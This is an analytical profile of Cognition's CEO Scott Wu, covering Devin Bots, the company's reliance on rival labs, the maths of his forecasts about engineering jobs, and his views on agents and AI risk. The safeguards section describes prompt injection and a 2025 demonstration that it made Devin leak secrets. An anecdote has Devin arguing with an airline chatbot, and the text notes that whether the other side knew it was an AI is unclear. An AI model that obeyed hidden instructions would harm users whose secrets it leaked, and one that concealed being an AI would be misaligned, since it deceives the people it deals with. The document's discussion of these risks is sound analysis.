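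The Bot joins a team's Slack, a workplace chat service, as a member. It keeps track of the project over weeks and contacts people when it is stuck or needs a decision. Several colleagues can direct the same Bot, including by text message. Part of the technology comes from the Interaction Company, a start-up that Cognition bought in July 2026 and that developed the AI assistant Poke. A customer can give each Bot a budget and compare what it spends with what it delivers.

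Cognition reported that use of Bots among a few dozen early customers grew tenfold in two weeks. New products often grow this fast from a tiny base, so it is too early to tell how well Bots work. The idea makes Wu's original bet on whole tasks riskier, because a mistake on the second day of a project can spoil two weeks of work.

Bots use different models for different parts of a project, with faster and cheaper ones for routine code. Some of these models are Cognition's own. SWE-1.6, from early 2026, became the most used model in Windsurf, and Cognition attributes its popularity to its price and speed. Its successor, SWE-1.7, came out in July and solved 77.8 percent of the problems in a multilingual version of SWE-bench, according to 创业邦's *三位华人，让AI自己写代码，估值3000亿* (2026). It also solved 42.3 percent of the problems in FrontierCode, a test that Cognition designed.

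Cognition built its latest models on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, rather than training them from scratch, as 智东西's *再融200亿！全球最贵AI编程独角兽诞生，三华人创业，超越Cursor* (2026) reports. This is a sensible way to save money, since Cognition can concentrate on software engineering and leave the most expensive stage of training to another lab. It also means Cognition relies on other labs to keep releasing strong models it can build on.

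### Suppliers that are also rivals

Cognition pays OpenAI and Anthropic for models, and both companies sell coding agents that compete with Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both have also launched always-on agents, Dots and Duet, that do much of what a Devin Bot does. When their models improve, Devin improves too, but customers have less reason to pay for it.

Wu believes that a product that can use any lab's models will keep its value. Customers want the best result for their money, and no single lab offers that for every kind of work. Cognition tests models on more than 100 categories of software task and sends each job to a suitable model. A lab, by contrast, has an incentive to send the work to its own models. Wu thinks competition among labs strengthens his position because it gives him more good models to choose from.

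Wu also expects that as AI becomes more capable, products will need to give people more tools for working with it. He disagrees with some people in Silicon Valley who expect models to become so capable that, in his words, "nothing else will matter at all". A programmer could simply accept or ignore an early assistant's suggestions, he argues, but somebody who hands over a whole project has to set priorities, follow progress and inspect the result. He compares this with an office, where even excellent engineers need whiteboards and scratch paper to work together.

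This is a good argument for the value of such tools, but a weaker one for Cognition, because OpenAI and Anthropic can build them too. In May, The Next Web described Cognition's strategy as partly a bet that the labs would not undercut their own customers by making equally capable agents. With Dots and Duet, the labs have at least started trying to make such agents.

They can also undercut Cognition on price. Suppose that a lab's agent and Devin do the same job equally well. Running the model costs the lab *k*, but the lab charges Cognition a higher price, *c*. Cognition sends a share *f* of the work to the lab's model and the rest to a model of its own that costs only *s*. Its average cost is *f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *s*, so it can match the lab's lowest sustainable price only if

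*f* ≤ (*k* − *s*) / (*c* − *s*).

With made-up costs of $2 for *k*, $5 for *c* and 50 cents for *s*, Cognition could send at most a third of the work to the lab. This limit explains why Wu puts so much effort into cheap models and routing work between them. In June 2026 Cognition launched Devin Fusion, a routing system that it advertised as matching the best models at 60 percent lower cost. But labs also have small models and can route work the same way.

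Forkast raises a related worry about falling prices. Anthropic cut by 75 percent what it charges for rereading text that a model has already processed, and agents do a lot of rereading. Cheaper models lower Cognition's costs, but they also make it cheaper for a customer to use the lab directly or build its own agent. Forkast thinks the effort of switching gives Cognition some protection, since a bank that has set up tens of thousands of developers on one system will not move them lightly.

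A lab can also cut off access to its models. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude models, a month before Wu bought the company. VentureBeat reported that access resumed once Cognition took over. Cognition can limit the damage from such a cut by switching models, and no lab can withdraw a model that Cognition runs itself. But if customers want Claude for their hardest problems, a cheaper substitute will not satisfy them.

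So far, demand has supported Wu, with Cognition's revenue nearly tripling in about six months while OpenAI and Anthropic were promoting their own coding agents. His broader view is that chipmakers, labs and companies that build on models will all do well because they solve different problems. He told Stripe that people always make fun of this view. Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC depend on each other, and both prosper. However, OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents that compete with Devin, whereas TSMC does not sell chips of its own design that compete with Nvidia's.

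Revenue alone is not enough to settle the dispute, because Cognition pays part of it to the AI labs it competes with and has not published how much. Wu is building a business that can last if that share is small and falling. A large share would mean that much of the growth belongs to his rivals.

Selling the company was another option. In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, Cognition's best-known independent rival, for $60 billion, and days later it approached Cognition, which did not pursue a deal.

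## Wu's public statements on jobs, AI agents and risk

Many people first saw Wu in a clip of him as a schoolboy at the 2010 MATHCOUNTS contest, which spread on social media in March 2024, the month Cognition launched Devin. In it, he answers questions before the quizmaster has finished reading them. NextShark's *Resurfaced video shows creator of world's 1st AI software engineer* reported millions of views, and NDTV's *Video of Devin creator Scott Wu's wicked fast math performance goes viral* described viewers wondering whether he was human. In a later Forbes profile, Shrivastava and Nieva asked whether Cognition's $2 billion valuation reflected a breakthrough or hype, and Jeremy Stern then profiled him for the business magazine Colossus.

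Wu has explained his views mostly in long podcast interviews, often with hosts who know him or do business with him. These hosts include Collison, whose company processes Cognition's payments, and Lonsdale, whose company gave Wu his first job. In the interviews, Wu discusses products in detail but says much less about what could go wrong.

### When engineers stop reading code

Wu made his most specific forecast when Collison asked when he would hire his last engineer. He guessed that in "two, three, four years" engineers would stop using code as their main interface. They would look at the product, tell the computer what to change and decide how to organise the data, but they mostly wouldn't look at the code. He also expected "way more software engineers, not fewer".

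The two men discussed GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as that week's new models, so the conversation took place in early August 2025. The forecast is therefore for sometime between August 2027 and August 2029. Wu gave a similar date in AI & I's *Cognition's CEO on What Comes After Code*, released on 24 September 2025. He expected code editors and agents to coexist for about three more years, until roughly September 2028, and people to dictate what they want to an agent after that.

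Wu's reasoning starts from a distinction the computer scientist Fred Brooks made famous in 1986. Essential complexity is the set of decisions about what a program should do, such as what happens when a customer's balance falls below zero. Accidental complexity is everything else, such as routine code and server settings. He said on Cheeky Pint that the decisions are the core of the job, but that engineers spend 80 or 90 percent of their time on the rest.

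If agents took over a share *s* of an engineer's time without creating any extra work, the engineer could do 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. Wu's estimate therefore implies a five- to tenfold gain. He said customers measured gains of 8 to 15 times on large code migrations, which are unusually repetitive. Brooks doubted that accidental work was close to nine tenths of the total.

Wu and Collison compared the change to programmers no longer reading assembly, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. Programmers could stop because compilers, the programs that produce those instructions, follow exact rules and hardly ever get the meaning wrong. A request in English leaves out details that an agent has to guess. Engineers can safely ignore the code only if agents ask about the details that matter or tests catch the wrong guesses.

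Sixteen months later, half of this has happened at Cognition. Wu told Lonsdale in 2026 that the company's engineers no longer write code. But his forecast was about reading code, and people can stop writing code long before they trust code they haven't read. In September 2025 he still wanted engineers to be present for the final review and read the changes line by line.

Wu's earlier forecast about competitive programming has held up well. He predicted on the investment podcast Invest Like the Best that AI would surpass the world's best competitive programmer within one to two years. The episode came out after Devin's launch, and at most 18 months later, in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from that year's ICPC World Finals, one more than the best human team. But contests are much easier to score than most engineering work.

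### Why he expects more engineers

Wu bases his forecast about jobs on the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but cheaper power would lead people to use far more engines. Wu thinks software is the best modern example because demand for it never seems to run out. He points to the bad software still in use, such as outdated bank websites and confusing healthcare portals.

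The argument depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose AI lets each engineer produce *g* times as much software, and the price falls to 1/*g* of what it was. If demand has a constant price elasticity *e*, meaning roughly that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by *e* percent, customers will buy *g*^*e* times as much. Dividing by the higher output per engineer, the number of engineers changes by a factor of

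*g*^(*e* − 1).

Employment grows only if the elasticity *e* is greater than 1. If engineers become three times as productive, their employment rises 73 percent when *e* is 1.5 and falls 42 percent when *e* is 0.5.

The real condition is stricter, because agents cost money. If engineers become three times as productive but the AI adds a sixth of the original cost, the price falls by half instead of two thirds, and *e* has to exceed about 1.6 before employment grows. The formula also holds only if extra software keeps needing people in the same proportion. If agents eventually build and maintain most of it without people, demand can rise sharply without creating many jobs.

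On AI & I, Wu argued that tractors and other machines had already automated most of the work people did 1,000 years ago, and that people found other things to do. Most of that new work was outside farming. People can eat only so much, so as farms became more productive they needed far fewer workers. Wu's example supports the view that people will still have work, but it is a good counterexample to the view that more people will work in an occupation once it is automated.

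So far, software has behaved more like coal. When higher-level languages replaced assembly, programmers became much more productive, and their number grew enormously. This is the best evidence for Wu's view, though programmers still had to write every line themselves.

The forecast also depends on who counts as an engineer. Wu defines the job as telling a computer what to do and making the decisions. A shop owner who has an agent build a stock-control system might qualify under that definition. If so, the number of engineers would grow almost automatically. A fair test would count only people whose main paid job is building software.

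### Beginners

When parents ask Wu whether their children should still study computer science, he answers "Absolutely, yes". He expects memorising syntax to matter less, and understanding how computers work and breaking down problems to matter more. Lenny's Newsletter summarises his view as a shift from "bricklayers" to "architects". Cognition hires on this basis, asking applicants to build their own version of Devin in six to eight hours.

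In an interview for Every's *AI & I*, Wu said that many professions put beginners through something like hazing, with years of dull work before the interesting part. He thinks that with Devin doing the dull work, they can skip a step and start as architects. He compared worries about this to teachers' protests against calculators. Calculators did not ruin mathematics, but they and computers eliminated the job of doing sums by hand.

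A company also has to be willing to hire a beginner as an architect. Junior employees used to learn judgment while doing routine work that paid for their training, but companies can now give that work to Devin instead. One of Wu's interviews was titled *How Devin replaces your junior engineers*. The publisher may have chosen the title, but it is in tension with Cognition's statement that technology should expand human capacity without "replacing meaningful work".

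US payroll data give some reason for concern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak by July 2025. Older developers did much better. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, so AI is probably not the only cause. The figures also end a month before Wu made his forecast, and the total number of engineers can rise while fewer beginners find work. But Wu expects beginners to benefit most, and they were already doing worst.

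Cognition's own hiring fits the same pattern. In August 2025 Wu said he liked to keep the core engineering team "very tight and very elite". The purchase of Windsurf had increased that team from 19 people to between 30 and 35. Of the company's first 35 or so employees, 21 had previously founded a company. Cognition is one small firm, so its hiring doesn't show what will happen across the industry, and its cheap software could create jobs at its customers. But Wu uses Devin to avoid hiring people for routine work, and his customers can do the same.

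### Does more code mean more software?

Two studies from 2026 test whether faster coding produces more useful software, an earlier step in Wu's argument. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share the company later reversed did not rise.

This is encouraging for Wu, since a large increase in bad code should have led to more reversals. But developers told to double a number can split their work into smaller pieces, and a company reverses only the mistakes it notices.

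Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

The smaller figure is the better guide to jobs, because customers pay for working software. With a productivity gain of 1.3 times, the formula gives modest changes of 14 percent more engineers at an elasticity of 1.5 and 12 percent fewer at 0.5. The gap between the figures suggests that people still spend a lot of time deciding what to build, checking it and releasing it, which protects their jobs for now.

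The download figure is more damaging to Wu's argument, which depends on people wanting much more software as it gets cheaper. However, downloads miss most of the internal software at banks and carmakers, Cognition's main customers, so demand there could be growing quickly without affecting the figure.

Wu has criticised companies that confuse AI use with results. On David Senra's podcast of 28 June 2026, he called tokenmaxxing "directionally correct" but said some companies had gone too far by ranking engineers on the tokens they used (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*). He would rank them by output instead.

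Events at several companies support him. Meta and Amazon dropped internal tracking after employees set AI to work on useless tasks to climb the rankings, Rogelberg writes. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. Wu said that expensive computing is "very clearly worth it" if engineers can ship three times as much. A much smaller gain would be enough. For an engineer who costs $20,000 a month, $1,500 of AI pays for itself once it raises the value of their work by 7.5 percent.

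That value is hard to measure. Wu told Collison that agents make measuring it easier, because a company often knows roughly how many hours a migration would have taken by hand. This comparison works for well-defined jobs. For new products, people could game a ranking by pull requests just as they could game one by tokens, and the gap between coding activity and releases shows how misleading such a ranking could be.

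In a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, 42 percent said regular AI use saved them about a day a week, but half of respondents were not using the time they saved for other strategic projects.

### Agents that act for people

Wu also expects agents to shop, book and negotiate for people. He said in 2025 that Cognition staff already asked Devin to order Amazon packages and food. When an airline cancelled Yan's flight, Devin argued with the airline's chatbot, demanded to speak to a human, cited a section of the contract and got the refund.

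Many websites try to block automated visitors, but Wu thinks they will need a way to let people delegate access to AI agents. A person signed in to a verified account could let an agent act in their browser and would be responsible for what it did. Collison summed up the idea as allowing bots "if you sign for them".

This is a sensible starting point, since a shop mostly needs to know who will pay and who is responsible if something goes wrong. But a signature does not determine who should bear the loss when an agent misunderstands its instructions or a scammer tricks it. The customer may not have been careless, and the company that built the agent can usually do more to prevent the mistake. The airline story raises another problem, because Wu did not say whether the airline's employee knew that the customer in the chat was an AI.

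In September 2025, Wu expected a mass-market personal agent within 12 months. By November 2026, OpenAI had launched Dots and Anthropic had launched Duet, neither of which is limited to coding. Wu was roughly right about the products, though their launch does not show that they have been widely adopted.

### Safeguards for Devin

Collison asked Wu in 2025 how large companies could trust Devin with enough access to be useful. Wu said Cognition strongly recommended against giving it access to production databases, which hold a company's live data. He knew of no case where this had caused harm, but saw no reason to take the chance. For everything else, he relied on the checks companies already use to catch human mistakes, mainly automated tests and human review of each pull request.

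Devin Bots need more than that, because they work for days or weeks with less supervision. Wu described several safeguards to Shao in November 2026:

- Each Bot runs on a separate cloud computer, away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops.
- Administrators choose which code repositories and tools it can use.
- Network controls are meant to stop it from sending data where it should not.

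The network controls address prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. The model may follow them as if they came from its user. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that such attacks could make Devin leak secrets. Wu's approach is to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, which is wiser than relying on the model to detect every attack.

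These limits cannot stop a Bot from misusing access it needs for its job. A Bot allowed to edit the payment code can break it, and one allowed to post in Slack can post something confidential. Companies therefore still have to decide which changes need a person's approval.

Wu calls the goal "self-driving software" and says it is "always up to the human where we're driving to". Deciding what to build gives people less control than approving each step. This matters more because human review is one of Wu's main safeguards, and he expects most engineers to stop looking at code by 2029 at the latest. Something else will then have to catch the errors that reviewers catch now. Better tests could catch many of them, but if agents write both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

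### General AI and risk

In August 2025, Wu told Collison, "I think we have AGI" (artificial general intelligence), though he admitted that the answer was partly facetious. On AI & I, he said that AI had already met most of the standards people would have set ten years earlier, such as passing for human in conversation, solving very hard technical problems and using tools in the real world. He doubted that any single cutoff for AGI made sense.

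He also objected to defining AGI as AI that does 80 percent of human work, because people move on to whatever machines cannot do and the work being measured keeps changing. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show how quickly AI will improve or how much disruption it will cause.

Wu told Collison that a rapid jump to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was probably not coming in the immediate future. He did not expect "some sudden shift, at least for the next few years", but said that this was very hard to predict and that nothing was impossible.

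His reason comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Wu thinks this method is getting closer to mastering any task with a clear measure of success. The hard part is then defining success for messy real work. In one of Cognition's training tasks, a model has to repair a broken monitoring dashboard and report a number from it. To do this, it has to identify a software package that is the wrong version, replace it and deal with the next error. It can't get the number without fixing the dashboard, so a computer can score the result reliably. Somebody has to design hundreds of such tasks for programming alone, and more for law, medicine and accounting.

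This is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress. Wu himself thinks agents will eventually learn on the job without hand-built tasks, which would remove much of the delay. Agents that write software can also help build the training tasks.

Defining success is also a central problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. A model can earn a high score in ways its designers never intended, and a more capable model may be better at finding them. In both interviews, Wu discussed defining success as a practical obstacle to building good products, but did not discuss what a powerful system might do if people defined it wrongly.

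Wu came closest to discussing catastrophe when he told Collison that mastering every benchmark would not lead to "pure ASI [artificial superintelligence], end of humanity, human knowledge work, or whatever". He was arguing that people would still have to define the tasks, and he did not explain how AI might cause a disaster or say how likely that was. When he mentioned "all the reasons that AGI or ACI is bad" in passing to Every, he seems to have meant the label rather than the dangers of the technology, because he and the host, Dan Shipper, had been criticising definitions of AGI.

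Neither Collison nor Shipper asked Wu about alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation. Wu gave no probability of disaster in either interview and neither supported nor opposed any AI law. His position on all three subjects is therefore unknown, and his silence is not evidence that he dismisses the risks or opposes regulation.
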